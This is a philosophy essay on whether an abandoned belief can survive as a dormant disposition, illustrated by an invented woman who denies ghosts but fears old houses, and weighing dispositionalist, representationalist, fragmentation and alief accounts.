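# Eradicated and dormant beliefs: can a belief that has been given up persist as a disposition?

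## What does it mean for a belief to be eradicated, and what for it to be dormant?

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean, roughly, the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. Beliefs can be mundane, and the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People also give up beliefs, as when children stop believing in Father Christmas, converts abandon the doctrines of their first church, or readers stop believing a story that a newspaper has retracted. But some people go on reacting as if they still held the old belief, which raises the question of whether it is gone, as it would seem, or persists in some inactive form.

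In an invented case, Ana grew up believing in ghosts, as her whole family did, and gave up the belief at twenty. Now, at thirty-five, she sincerely says no if a friend asks whether there are ghosts, and she says the same to herself, but she will not sleep alone in an old house.

There is nothing exotic about Ana. The American writer Oliver Wendell Holmes Sr., in an *Atlantic Monthly* piece of 1872 that the quotation collection WIST (2010) reproduces, thought that nobody ever entirely loses the superstitious fears of childhood, and he borrowed a famous woman's remark about ghosts: "I don't believe in them, but I am afraid of them, nevertheless." Holmes used the remark to illustrate his view that the beliefs of our tribe are indelible. The woman herself claimed something else, namely that the belief had gone and the fear had not. So there is already more than one way to describe Ana, and it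 is worth setting the main ones out:

- *Her belief is dormant.* It is still present and does not show itself, because nothing triggers it or because something holds it back. By day her considered opinions keep it down; alone at night in an old house, they may not.
- *Her belief is eradicated.* The state that made her a believer no longer exists, and to believe in ghosts again she would have to form the belief anew. Her dislike of old houses has some other cause, such as burglars or bad wiring.
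- *Her belief is eradicated but has left a residue.* A residue is an after-effect of a former belief, here a fear, that need not itself be a belief.
- *She would readily form the belief again.* She does not believe in ghosts now, but one creaking stair at two in the morning could change that.

A person can easily have both a residue of a former belief and a readiness to relapse into it. The fear that keeps Ana out of old houses may also be what would persuade her, one night, that a ghost is upstairs.

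### Beliefs out of mind

At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry believes plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, he has the belief *occurrently*. The rest of the time he has it *dispositionally*, which means he would think it in the right circumstances. In the same sense, a woman who runs a six-minute mile can be said to do so even while she is asleep. Memory is often pictured as a warehouse where beliefs are stored, and thinking a belief as fetching it from there.

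It is hard to do without the idea of dispositional belief. The British philosopher H. H. Price, in his Gifford Lectures on *The Dispositional Analysis* of belief, remarked that he had believed for many years that Rome dates from 753 BC, though he had obviously not been thinking about it all that time. If we held a belief only while thinking it, we would lose most of our beliefs whenever we fell asleep. Price also insisted that dispositions can begin and end, which people tend to overlook. A rubber band is elastic even when nobody is stretching it, but it loses its elasticity after some days in strong sunlight.

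The rubber band is a fair model of the difference between dormant and eradicated beliefs. A sound band and a perished one may look the same in a drawer until you pull them. In Ana's case, the equivalent test gives mixed results. Harry's belief shows as soon as someone asks him about plaid ties, but Ana says no when asked about ghosts. If she still has the belief, something must be holding it back just when the question would normally bring it out. It would then be what philosophers call a masked disposition, one that is present while something prevents its usual effect. Harry's belief, by contrast, is dormant while he thinks about lunch only because nothing has prompted it.

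### Present, active, reportable

Three questions about a state can have different answers: whether it is present, whether it is active, and whether its owner can report it. People are inclined to say that Ana believes in ghosts "unconsciously", but that word does not distinguish between these questions.

"Occurrent" is similarly ambiguous. Matthew Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, notes that some philosophers use it to mean conscious, while others use it to mean active, that is, playing a part in action or reasoning whether or not anyone notices. In his example, he realises that he needs food for a party, pictures the market and sets off. His belief that the market sells food guides him without his ever thinking it, though he could report it if someone asked. A belief can also be active while it remains stored, just as a song, Frise observes elsewhere, can be saved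 on a computer and playing on it at the same time.

A person can hold a belief and act on it without being able to report it. Later in the Gifford Lectures' *The Dispositional Analysis*, Price described a person who shows most of the signs of a belief. He acts on it, he is surprised by evidence against it and soon forgets that evidence, and he fears things that would be unlikely to happen unless it were true. Yet when he puts the proposition to himself, he answers "No, of course not". Price recommended saying that this man believes it unconsciously. He was willing to treat this as only advice about words, and he defended it by arguing that a stricter vocabulary would draw attention away from something that needs explaining.

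That seems reasonable as advice about words, but it does not settle Ana's case. Price asked for all or most of the other signs, and Ana may show only two: she is afraid, and she stays away. Believers also use a belief as a premise and draw conclusions from it. If Ana believed in ghosts, we would expect her to wonder sometimes whether her dead grandmother can see her, or to be mildly surprised when a friend reports a quiet night in the old family house. If this never happens and all she feels is a tight stomach on the stairs, her fear looks more like a residue of the old belief, perhaps one of the automatic responses that the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls aliefs.

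Price described another, even closer case in *Half-Belief*, from his Gifford Lectures, about a man who half-believes that there are ghosts in a churchyard. He will happily cross it by day, or with other people, but on a dark night he keeps away from it if he is alone. Such half-beliefs come and go with the setting although the evidence stays the same, and people easily set them aside when something else matters more. A man who normally walks round ladders will go under one to catch a train. Price's explanation was that the half-believer's mind is slightly divided, with one part that believes and another that does not, each operating in different circumstances.

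On that account, the daytime denial and the night-time belief could both be genuine, and the belief would be dormant by day. Whether Ana fits the account depends largely on what she would say in the dark. If she would still say that there are no ghosts, even while begging a friend to come over, she is unlike a half-believer who really does assent while the mood lasts. If she would instead say that there is a ghost on the stairs, the question is whether she has believed in ghosts all along.

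### Being ready to believe

The American philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe in a 1994 paper, "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe", reprinted in his book *Rational belief* (2015). A dispositional belief is one that a person already has, while a *disposition to believe* is a readiness to form a belief that the person does not have. For example, hardly anyone has ever considered whether 7,316 is greater than 41, but nearly everyone accepts that it is as soon as they are asked. On Audi's view, they did not believe it beforehand. They were only disposed to believe it, and the question prompted them to form the belief. The difference is partly between reaching a proposition by "a retrieval process that draws on memory" (Audi's phrase, quoted in *Rational Belief*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) and reaching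 it only by forming a belief.

Audi distinguishes a disposition to believe from a mere ability to believe. With enough evidence, most people could come to believe almost anything, but someone with a disposition to believe a proposition already has the causal basis for the belief and need only think of the proposition to believe it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this distinction valuable but unfinished, which seems right, since it leaves open how much of a basis is enough and whether the person must be calm when the thought occurs to her. It still helps to separate three possibilities. Ana may still believe in ghosts. She may have stopped believing, but have kept such vivid memories of her grandmother's stories, and such a habit of hearing creaks in old timber as footsteps, that the thought of a ghost in the right surroundings would make her believe in one. Or she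 may be merely capable of believing, as any sceptic is, and need to see something like an actual apparition first. Audi was writing about beliefs that a person has not yet formed, but the distinction also applies readily to beliefs that she once formed and has lost.

This matters a great deal in cases like Ana's. Even if one bad night would make her a believer again, it doesn't follow that some part of her never stopped believing. The arithmetic example shows that being ready to believe something is different from already believing it, since people assent instantly to propositions that they never believed before.

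Not everyone will accept Audi's verdict on the numbers. It seems natural to say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that you already believe the number of planets to be less than 10, and less than 11, and so on up. Many philosophers call beliefs of this kind implicit. If they are right, prompt assent is sometimes a sign of a belief that was there already. But the person who accepts these propositions about planets has another belief from which they obviously follow. "There are ghosts" does not follow from anything that Ana accepts, or at least it should not. (It might, if she rejected ghosts in general at twenty and never got round to reconsidering the figure she saw in the hall when she was seven.)

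A better argument for dormancy appeals to simplicity, though it supports a dormant belief in Ana only weakly. Suppose you put your phone in your pocket, and an hour later it rings and you reach for it. As Frise sets out the usual reasoning, it is simpler to suppose that your belief about the phone lay dormant for the hour than that it vanished and you formed it again. But nothing happened during that hour to make you doubt where the phone was. Ana spent fifteen years sincerely denying her old belief before its possible return, so anyone who thinks the belief lasted must also suppose that something kept it inactive all that time.

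Frise then attacks the reasoning even for phones. He reports that psychologists have almost universally abandoned the warehouse picture of memory. Information changes when it enters memory, as it settles there, and with the circumstances in which a person recalls it. Whether she endorses what she recalls depends on how confident she feels at the time. Frise argues that if having a belief meant keeping an inner record with exactly the right content, we would have no stored beliefs at all, and Audi's contrast between retrieving a belief and forming one would apply to very little in real life. He leaves open the alternative that a belief is a set of dispositions, which can last without such a record. How widely Audi's distinction applies therefore depends partly on what a belief is.

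Giving up a belief also differs from forgetting. *Forgetting* (Frise, 2018) describes several ways of failing to remember. The record may no longer exist, in which case the person would have to learn the thing again. It may exist but stay out of reach whatever reminders she gets. Or she may be able to reach it but not do so on this occasion. Eradication resembles losing the record, and dormancy resembles having a record that one cannot or does not reach. But Ana hasn't forgotten anything. She can retell her grandmother's stories in detail and explain what she used to make of them, but she no longer takes them to be true. A belief can therefore cease to exist while all the information in it stays in memory, so a man's ability to recite his childhood creed is no reason to think that he still holds it.

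### What turns on the answer

The first question for Ana is whether she knows her own mind. Price argued in the Gifford Lectures that if a belief is a disposition, its owner has no privileged view of it. She has to work out what she is disposed to do from what she has done and felt, much as her friends would. Price thought a sincere "no" was quite strong evidence, but her history with old houses is evidence too. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* likewise starts from Gilbert Ryle's idea that to believe something is to be ready to do many kinds of thing, only one of which is saying so. Ana is therefore mistaken about herself when she denies a dormant belief, but she is right if all she has left is a residue of fear.

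Dormant and eradicated beliefs also differ in their risk of relapse. If Ana's belief is dormant, it can return when something triggers it or when whatever suppressed it weakens. She would need no new reason to believe, and exhaustion or grief might be enough. If the belief has been eradicated, she would have to acquire it again from some source. This difference can be hard to observe, because someone with a strong disposition to believe, who already has the right basis for a belief, may form it about as fast as someone else retrieves one.

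It is hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Suppose that readers of a retracted story say, a week later, that they do not believe it. The retraction may have removed the belief, or it may only have made the story less likely to come to mind. *Mnemonic accessibility affects statement believability* (*Cognition*, 2018) gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. It examines what happens when people listen to others rehearse some beliefs and leave out the rest, and reports that how easily a statement comes to mind affects how believable it seems. If a story has lost credibility merely because nobody repeats it, repetition might restore it.

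A therapist would have to decide whether to treat Ana's fear itself or a dormant belief behind it. She already agrees that there are no ghosts, so if the fear is a residue, further argument will do little, and spending a few nights in old houses, first with company and then alone, looks more promising. If a dormant belief is producing the fear, she might get used to one house and still believe in ghosts in the next.

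## Does the answer depend on what a belief is?

Ana's therapist wants to know whether a belief in ghosts is still there, and philosophers disagree about what she should look for. Some say she should look for an item in Ana's mind, which could be there unused, like a library book that nobody has borrowed in years. Others say she should look only for a pattern in what Ana does, feels and thinks, and that once she knows the whole pattern, there is nothing more to find.

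### Two theories of belief

*Representationalists* take a belief to be a relation between a person and a mental representation, which is something in the mind that carries a content, such as that there is beer in the fridge. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a version on which people literally store beliefs, as computers store data. On their view, a stored item counts as a belief, rather than a hope with the same content, because of how the mind acquires, keeps and revises it. They leave it to psychologists to discover the laws involved. They also think people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict each other, and use different fragments in different situations. The philosopher David Lewis gave a mild example of contradictory beliefs from his own life. He believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west,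 and that the two were parallel.

On this theory, a belief can remain intact for decades without being retrieved. It is gone only if the representation no longer exists or no longer plays the role that made it a belief.

*Dispositionalists* explain belief in terms of a person's dispositions rather than an inner item. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, proposes that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the cluster of dispositions we associate with believing it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, to go there when she wants one, to feel surprise if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions concern behaviour, conscious experience and reasoning. No single one is necessary or sufficient, and how close the match has to be depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel compares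 believing with having a personality trait such as a hot temper, which a person can have to some extent or in some respects.

For a dispositionalist, a belief can be partly gone. If Ana has kept a few of a believer's dispositions and lost the rest, the dispositionalist can list which she has kept and decline to say whether she "really" believes.

### A fading name

Both sides have used the forgetting of a name as a test case. Schwitzgebel introduced the example in *In-Between Believing* (2001) and repeated it in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). At college he could easily recall the surname of his roommate's best friend. Later his recall weakened, but he could still have recognised the name among similar ones. Recognition then became less reliable, until he had forgotten the name completely. On his view, the belief did not disappear at any precise moment. For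 years he acted in some respects like someone who believed this was the man's name, and in other respects not.

Schwitzgebel was losing an old telephone number from Berkeley in the same gradual way. With the right prompt he might be very confident of the number, and without it he might have no idea. A single degree of belief would not describe both conditions, so he argues that this kind of forgetting is not simply a loss of confidence.

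Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, give a representationalist reading. In their version, you are forgetting that an old university friend was called Konstantin. After twenty years you can still recall the name with some effort, or correct someone who gets it slightly wrong. After forty you might let the mistake pass, but a multiple-choice list or a mention of a memorable incident could still bring the name back. They conclude that the representation is still somewhere in the brain and that only your access to it has declined. Access can decline by degrees even if storage does not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that representations may differ in how many mental systems can reach them, how easily, and in how wide a range of conditions.

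That is a good explanation of the middle years, although the prompts prove less than Moore and Botterill suggest. A person guessing from a list of four names will pick the right one a quarter of the time. Someone who does better than that may still have kept only part of the name, such as an initial K and three syllables. Schwitzgebel asks what it could mean for a representation to be "half-stored", and a damaged record of this kind seems a fair answer. In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) makes the related point that an impressionist painting of the Houses of Parliament represents them less accurately than a scale model does. So representationalists can explain the decline partly by deterioration of the record itself, rather than only by loss of access to it.

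The theories differ most over the end of the process, when no prompt can bring the memory back. For a representationalist, the record may be gone, or it may be intact but inaccessible. A dispositionalist treats these as the same condition, because the person would do, feel and think the same things in either case. Rowbottom offers a third description, in which the memory stays fully present but the *belief* ends when the memory becomes impossible to reach. That seems to fit ordinary usage. If no reminder could ever bring back Konstantin's name, it would be odd to insist that you still believe he was called that, even if a perfect brain scan showed that the record was intact.

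### Right answers from a man who thinks he has forgotten

People can also be wrong about whether they have forgotten something. In *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966), the philosopher Colin Radford imagined Jean, a French-speaking Canadian who is convinced that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, Jean thinks he is guessing, but he gets several dates right, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I, and it turns out that he had once learned them. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date of Elizabeth's death but did not believe it, because he had no confidence in it.

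The verdict is controversial because most philosophers have thought that anyone who knows something must also believe it. But in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) argue from five cases of their own that some people know a thing while believing it at most in an in-between way. A dispositionalist can readily say this about Jean, who produces the date when pressed but would not bet much on it or correct a friend who said 1605.

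Representationalists can say that Jean has a stored belief, which guides his answers although he does not realise that he is remembering. Or they can say that he has stored the information without believing it, but then they need to explain what else belief requires. On either view, Jean's honest statement that he has forgotten his history is poor evidence that he no longer has the information stored.

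Jean's case is only partly like Ana's, though. Before the quiz, Jean had no opinion about when Elizabeth died, whereas Ana has a firm opinion about ghosts that contradicts the belief in question. Jean's example shows that people can retain information after they are no longer aware of having it, but not that a belief can persist after someone has rejected it.

### The packed glass

If rejection leaves a belief in place, something must keep that belief from having its usual effects. Philosophers who study dispositions have described two ways this can happen. They started from the simple idea that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck.

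Mark Johnston, in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), raised the problem of a fragile glass with packing inside it. The glass does not break when knocked, but it is still fragile. The packing *masks* the fragility. Alexander Bird's *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998) discusses a similar interference, in which a man swallows poison and then takes an antidote. The poison is still poisonous, but the antidote interrupts the process that would have killed him.

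C. B. Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) introduced the *fink*. Martin imagined a machine that cuts the current in a live wire the instant anything touches the wire, so the disposition itself disappears just as its trigger arrives. A finkish glass would turn tough whenever a hammer came near and become fragile again afterwards. The machine could also work in reverse, making a dead wire live on contact.

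Both devices have counterparts in Ana's case. If her belief is masked, she still has it while she tells her friend no. If it is finkish, the question makes her think about the evidence and she stops believing until she is alone in the dark again, so her "no" is true whenever anyone asks. The reversed machine resembles Audi's disposition to believe, since in both cases the test produces what it seems to detect.

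### When suppression amounts to loss

Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism allows for masks, though he prefers to call them excusing conditions. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but does not offer any to a thirsty guest. If he is stingy, or if speaking would set off a bomb, we excuse his silence and still say he believes it. The excuse works because the deviation is contained. Without the bomb, Joe would act as a believer does, and even with it he can go on thinking about the beer. Excusing conditions also answer one of Rowbottom's complaints about the fading name. Rowbottom noted that even a student who lives across the hall from Konstantin may fail to recall the name when blind drunk, which would make every belief an in-between one. But we can excuse this lapse because drunkenness is a temporary and fairly narrow condition.

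A disposition can be permanently masked without being lost. A glass left in its packing for a century is fragile the whole time. Schwitzgebel discusses a parallel case, Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary creatures who have beliefs about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. They can still expect rain and feel surprised when it stays dry. Schwitzgebel counts them as believers because of this inner life, and adds that without it we would have no reason to.

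So it matters how much the suppression covers. If Ana kept quiet about ghosts all her life but privately expected to meet one, she would have a permanently masked belief. But if she never expected to meet one, never reasoned as if ghosts existed, and would be astonished to see one, a dispositionalist could call the belief masked only by pointing to what she would be like if whatever suppressed it were removed.

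That "if" is much clearer for a glass than for a person. You can remove the packing without changing the glass, but removing Ana's reasons for rejecting ghosts would change her mind, and a great many people would believe in ghosts if you changed their minds enough. Heat treatment, unlike packing, toughens a glass by altering it, and the toughened glass is not fragile even if someone could reverse the treatment. Ana's rejection may be more like heat treatment than like packing.

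A reasonable rule is that suppression masks a belief if the old pattern would return once some separate interference stopped, with no new reason to believe. Shame or a constant effort to think of something else might be such an interference. Suppression amounts to loss when the person has revised her outlook so thoroughly that nothing is left to suppress. Some cases fall between these. Schwitzgebel's Geraldine sincerely denies over lunch that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel does not think she has a true belief hidden behind the denial. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she holds both beliefs, and that the discomfort of the conflict explains why she is so hard on a friend whose daughter uses drugs. That explanation is an advantage of their reading, but a dispositionalist could accept much of the psychology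 and still refuse to call either state a full belief.

### Can the underlying basis settle it?

An obvious reply to this talk of patterns is to look for the structure that underlies Ana's belief, and call the belief masked if the structure is there and eradicated if it isn't. The packed glass is still fragile because packing doesn't change the way its atoms are bonded. Philosophers call such a structure the *categorical basis* of a disposition.

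This works well for glass, but only because people have learned from broken glasses which structure to look for. They do not have that knowledge about beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it hopeless to match a belief with a brain area or a kind of brain area, since nobody has found a general rule for doing so. They conclude that the basis must be psychological, and that mental representations are the natural candidates. If representations play the causal role, they argue, a dispositionalist who appeals to the basis has in effect become a representationalist.

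Even then, finding the representation would not be enough. Ana can recite her grandmother's stories, so a representation of ghosts on the stairs survives in her whether or not she believes in them. The investigator would also have to find out whether it still works as a belief, for example whether Ana uses it as a premise, which is a question about what the representation is disposed to do. Moore and Botterill, writing from the representationalist side, make a similar concession when they warn against treating possession of a representation as settling what a person really believes.

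Schwitzgebel would let someone identify a belief with its basis, provided that the basis and the pattern went together in every situation the laws of nature allow. On that condition, the basis could never overrule the pattern, because evidence for one would always be evidence for the other. Appealing to the basis therefore helps mainly when an investigator has already established what the structure does. Examining that structure might then show that an inactive belief was still in place, just as examining the bonds in a packed glass would show that it was still fragile.

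### What each side would accept as evidence

To show that a belief was gone, a representationalist would test for it in many ways. She would vary the prompts, test recognition as well as recall, and look for effects on unconscious mental processes. She could also measure response times, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that, other things being equal, people judge what they have stored faster than what they must infer. For example, someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 than to agree that there are eight.

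They add that speed alone cannot decide the matter, since it may take longer to retrieve an old password than to work out that the universe contains more atoms than there have been President Bushes. Ana's case is also harder to test because she would say "false" to "there are ghosts" whether her old belief was dormant or eradicated, so the experimenter would have to time something other than her agreement. And however many ways of retrieving the belief failed, another might have succeeded. A representationalist can collect good evidence that a record has gone, but an inaccessible record could produce many of the same results.

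A dispositionalist would survey Ana's life widely, asking whether she avoids churchyards as well as old houses, whether she still explains a missing ring by human carelessness when she is tired and alone, and whether she is surprised if a medium gets something right. If she always responded as someone without the belief would, allowing for excusable exceptions, the belief would be gone, and no discovery about her memory could change that. But a survey can only sample her dispositions, and some of them concern situations she may never meet. Dispositionalists can therefore be wrong about whether a belief has gone, even though they do not expect to find it underlying the dispositions.

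### The main objections

Representationalism seems to make beliefs too easy to acquire and too hard to lose. Schwitzgebel's 2022 article cites Mandelbaum's view that a person who hears the sentence "dogs are made of paper" comes to believe it, even if she rejects it at once as absurd, because her mind stores the representation, which starts to influence her thinking. She also believes that dogs are not made of paper. If Mandelbaum is right, Ana's lifelong sceptical friends presumably believe in ghosts too, since they have heard ghost stories. There would be hardly any never-believers to compare Ana with, and giving up a belief would hardly ever eradicate it.

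Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are prepared to accept surprises of this sort. They regard everyday talk about belief as a poor guide to what people have stored, and would let the science of belief correct it. That is consistent, but it changes the question, because Ana wanted to know how she differs from her friends. Moore and Botterill's reply is more helpful. They say a representation may affect only one mental system, or come into play once in a lifetime, and they see no need for a rule about when that is enough for real belief. This avoids the absurd result, but it gives up the sharp line between having a belief and lacking it, which seemed to make the theory attractive. Their view of what Ana believes, as opposed to what she has stored, is quite close to Schwitzgebel's.

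In his forthcoming chapter *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel adds what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification, which is the problem of identifying the particular representations that are causally responsible. Ana once believed that there were ghosts, that the dead could walk, and that something lived on her grandmother's landing. It is unclear whether she stored all of these separately or stored one and derived the others, so it is also unclear which record she would have to lose for her belief to be gone.

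The most serious objection to dispositionalism is that it describes behaviour without explaining it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum remark that fragility alone never breaks a glass, because something has to strike it. They argue that a disposition to act likewise produces no action until some mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. They also cite the sleeper effect, in which a claim that someone rejected because of its source becomes more convincing as she stops associating it with that source. They find it hard to see how a disposition could grow stronger without being exercised.

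Schwitzgebel can answer both points. He allows that every disposition may have a basis that does the causing, and that people may even have an inner representation whenever they believe something. He only denies that believing consists in having such a basis or representation, just as psychologists would not define extraversion as the position of some undiscovered switch in the brain. He can answer the point about the sleeper effect by noting that dispositions often change without being exercised, as Price's rubber band did and as cement does when it gets stronger overnight without bearing any weight. It is therefore unsurprising that a reader becomes readier to accept a story when she forgets why she distrusted it.

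Moore and Botterill raise a different objection that is harder to answer, which is that what people do with a belief depends on everything else they think and want. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. And many beliefs, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena, have little connection with most people's everyday desires. The Napoleon belief seems to dispose people only to give the right answer if asked, and only if they want to be informative. If so few dispositions go with a belief, a dispositionalist has very little basis for distinguishing a dormant belief from a lost one.

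Schwitzgebel's best reply is that he never set out to define belief by behaviour alone. He can refer to a person's other beliefs and desires, and he counts the conclusions she would draw and the surprise she would feel. A man who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena should infer that Napoleon died on an island, and be surprised by a plaque in Paris marking his deathbed. This adds some dispositions to the pattern, but there are still few for a fact that the man never uses. The objection is weaker for a belief in ghosts, which would affect where Ana sleeps, how she interprets noises, and whether she thinks her grandmother can hear her.

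## When old fears and habits survive, has the old belief survived?

Ana says there are no ghosts, but she will not sleep alone in an old house. Schwitzgebel describes a similar conflict in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. His imaginary Kaipeng has read the Stoics and become convinced that death is not bad. He can recite their arguments and accepts them every time he goes through them. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, is sorry when a good person dies, and takes steps to stay alive. Fear of pain, sympathy for the dead person's friends, and a sense of duty only partly explain these reactions. Miri Albahari raises the same problem about people who judge that there is no self, and Freud raises it about people who no longer believe in omens but still find a coincidence uncanny.

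Kaipeng's trembling may never have depended on a belief. Babies and horses flinch from danger without believing that death is bad, so he could have lost that belief and kept a fear that was there before it. Ana, by contrast, learned to fear old houses from the same stories that made her believe in ghosts. That ties her fear more closely to her old belief, but it doesn't show that she still believes in ghosts, since the fear could outlast the belief as a limp can outlast a broken leg.

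### Two beliefs at once

David Lewis had no trouble getting around Princeton with inconsistent beliefs about its streets and its railway. In *Seeing and believing*, Andy Egan explains such cases by proposing that people have several separate systems of belief, which guide different parts of what they do. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) deals more generally with people who can use information for some purposes but not for others. On this account, Kaipeng believes that death is not bad and also believes that it is. The first belief guides him in the seminar room and the second on the battlefield.

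Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) give a more detailed version of this fragment theory in *The Fragmentation of Belief*. In their version, people normally revise one fragment at a time. Two contradictory beliefs in the same fragment prompt a revision to remove the conflict, but in different fragments they can coexist indefinitely. A person can also have many copies of the same belief, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to revise.

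This would explain Ana's history well. She heard about ghosts at bedtime, at funerals, and on her grandmother's landing. When she gave up the belief at twenty, perhaps in a college library, she revised whichever copies of it were active there. The copies from the landing could have stayed unchanged for fifteen years, dormant because nothing in her daily life activated them.

Part of the evidence for fragments comes from an experiment by Vul and Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked each question again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess, and more so after the three-week delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that people consulted different fragments on the two occasions. But people might have a single store of information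 about airports and draw on it unreliably. Averaging their guesses would still tend to improve accuracy, as it does when you weigh one parcel twice on an unsteady scale.

Another difficulty is that Ana can have both reactions at once. She lies awake in the old house, tells herself that there are no ghosts, and is frightened anyway. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, allows that two fragments can merge when both are active. We might then expect her to notice the contradiction and resolve it after a few such nights. He says only that they *can* merge, so her case does not refute him, but the theory explains less if fragments can be said to merge or stay apart to fit each case.

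In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues more generally that philosophers who talk about fragments are usually not picking out anything psychological. That seems too harsh on Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who define fragments by what a person can access together and derive predictions from this definition. But they admit they have no idea what evidence would distinguish badly organised information from a bad way of searching it.

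### In between

Schwitzgebel thinks it only causes confusion to say, without qualification, that someone believes a thing and also believes the opposite. Once we have said that Kaipeng argues like a Stoic but trembles like everyone else, adding that he has two contradictory beliefs tells us nothing more. Schwitzgebel compares this to his own computer, which was mostly stable but tended to be unstable after a print job. Nobody would insist that it was therefore both stable and unstable.

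His alternative depends on separating *judgment* from belief. He treats a judgment as an event in which someone affirms a proposition on a particular occasion, and a belief as a lasting pattern of dispositions. Kaipeng makes the Stoic judgment whenever he considers the matter, but the rest of his life doesn't fully reflect it, so he is somewhere between believing that death is not bad and failing to believe it. A simple yes or no may still be good enough for a particular purpose. Someone predicting what Kaipeng will say in a debate can reasonably say that he believes it, while a general deciding where to station him can reasonably say he doesn't.

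Not every lapse puts a person in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel accepts that a man who trembles on a glass floor high in the air still believes that the floor will hold him. The man's odd reactions are limited to a narrow range, and he does not reason as if the floor were unsafe. Kaipeng's grief and caution extend much further. Ana seems closer to the man on the glass floor. If fear and avoidance are her only symptoms, Schwitzgebel could say that she disbelieves in ghosts, with an exception at night.

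His reasons for preferring this account are partly practical. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021) argues that to believe something fully, a person must also live accordingly, and that thinking of belief this way draws attention to what matters most. The argument works well for Juliet, a professor in his earlier paper. She sincerely maintains that all races are equally intelligent, but a good comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white one. Her students have good reason to care about more than her sincerity. The argument is less persuasive for Ana, who wrongs nobody when she fails to live up to her disbelief in ghosts. Ana's therapist also wants to know what is causing the fear, and could not learn that from the verdict that Ana is in between.

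### A fear without a belief

Tamar Gendler's examples include visitors to the Grand Canyon who are terrified on a glass walkway they know is safe, and people who refuse to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces. She thinks these people have an *alief* rather than a false belief about the glass or the fudge. She defines an alief as an "innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus" in a particular way (quoted in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*). Aliefs are typically automatic and emotional, and they involve no view about whether the thing is really there. Gendler can say that Kaipeng believes death is not bad but has an alief that makes him tremble. Similarly, Ana would no longer believe in ghosts, but a creaking stair would set off an alief that the old belief left behind.

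Gendler's main argument is that beliefs by their nature change in response to evidence, whereas aliefs change with habit. Schwitzgebel replies that she exaggerates the difference. When he starts parking in a new place, he soon stops walking automatically towards the old one, and people's considered judgments often depend as much on their politics as on the evidence. He is right that the boundary is blurred, but he also says that adjusting to the new parking place may take some time, which is roughly what Gendler would predict for a habit.

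Mental imagery could also produce the fear without the belief. *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery* argues that biased reactions come from such imagery, meaning perceptual processing that no sensory input directly triggers. If something similar is true of Ana, she hears a creak and half sees the figure from her grandmother's stories. The image could frighten her even if she doesn't take it to be accurate, as a horror film can.

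### A state with gaps in it

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that *implicit attitudes* are more sophisticated than habits but fall short of beliefs. Implicit attitudes are automatic evaluations that psychologists try to measure indirectly, for example by timing how fast people sort faces together with pleasant or unpleasant words. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy calls them *patchy endorsements* because they take part in only some of the inferences that a belief would, and respond to only some kinds of evidence.

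Levy's examples come from the psychology of contagion. People will pay extra for a sweater they think a celebrity has worn, but less if they hear it has since been washed. Association can't easily explain the drop in price, because people have pleasant associations with clean laundry. They seem to have drawn a conclusion about what washing removes. But in another experiment, by Rozin and colleagues, people preferred a drink made with sugar from a jar labelled as sugar to a drink made with sugar from a jar labelled "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Levy thinks the processes behind this preference failed to register "not", and in *Am I A Racist?* he calls this a dramatic restriction on what someone can infer.

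For Ana, this would mean that her state could lead her to some conclusions about ghosts but not to others that were just as obvious. Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, doubts that such states form a separate kind. She argues that Levy needs every implicit attitude to be less responsive to evidence than any belief, with a clear gap between the two groups, whereas many implicit attitudes do respond to evidence and some ordinary beliefs respond to it poorly. If she is right, "patchy endorsement" may still describe Ana's state well, but that would not show that the state isn't a belief.

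### No fact about what she really believes

In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) question whether a person's unconscious mind contains separate beliefs and desires corresponding to the ones we attribute to her, as most of this debate assumes. They think it consists of a large body of dispositions without that structure. When we say that Ana believes or wants something, we are using a simplified model of those dispositions. The model works well for most people on most subjects, because what they say and do is consistent. When someone's words and actions conflict, there may be no fact about what she really believes.

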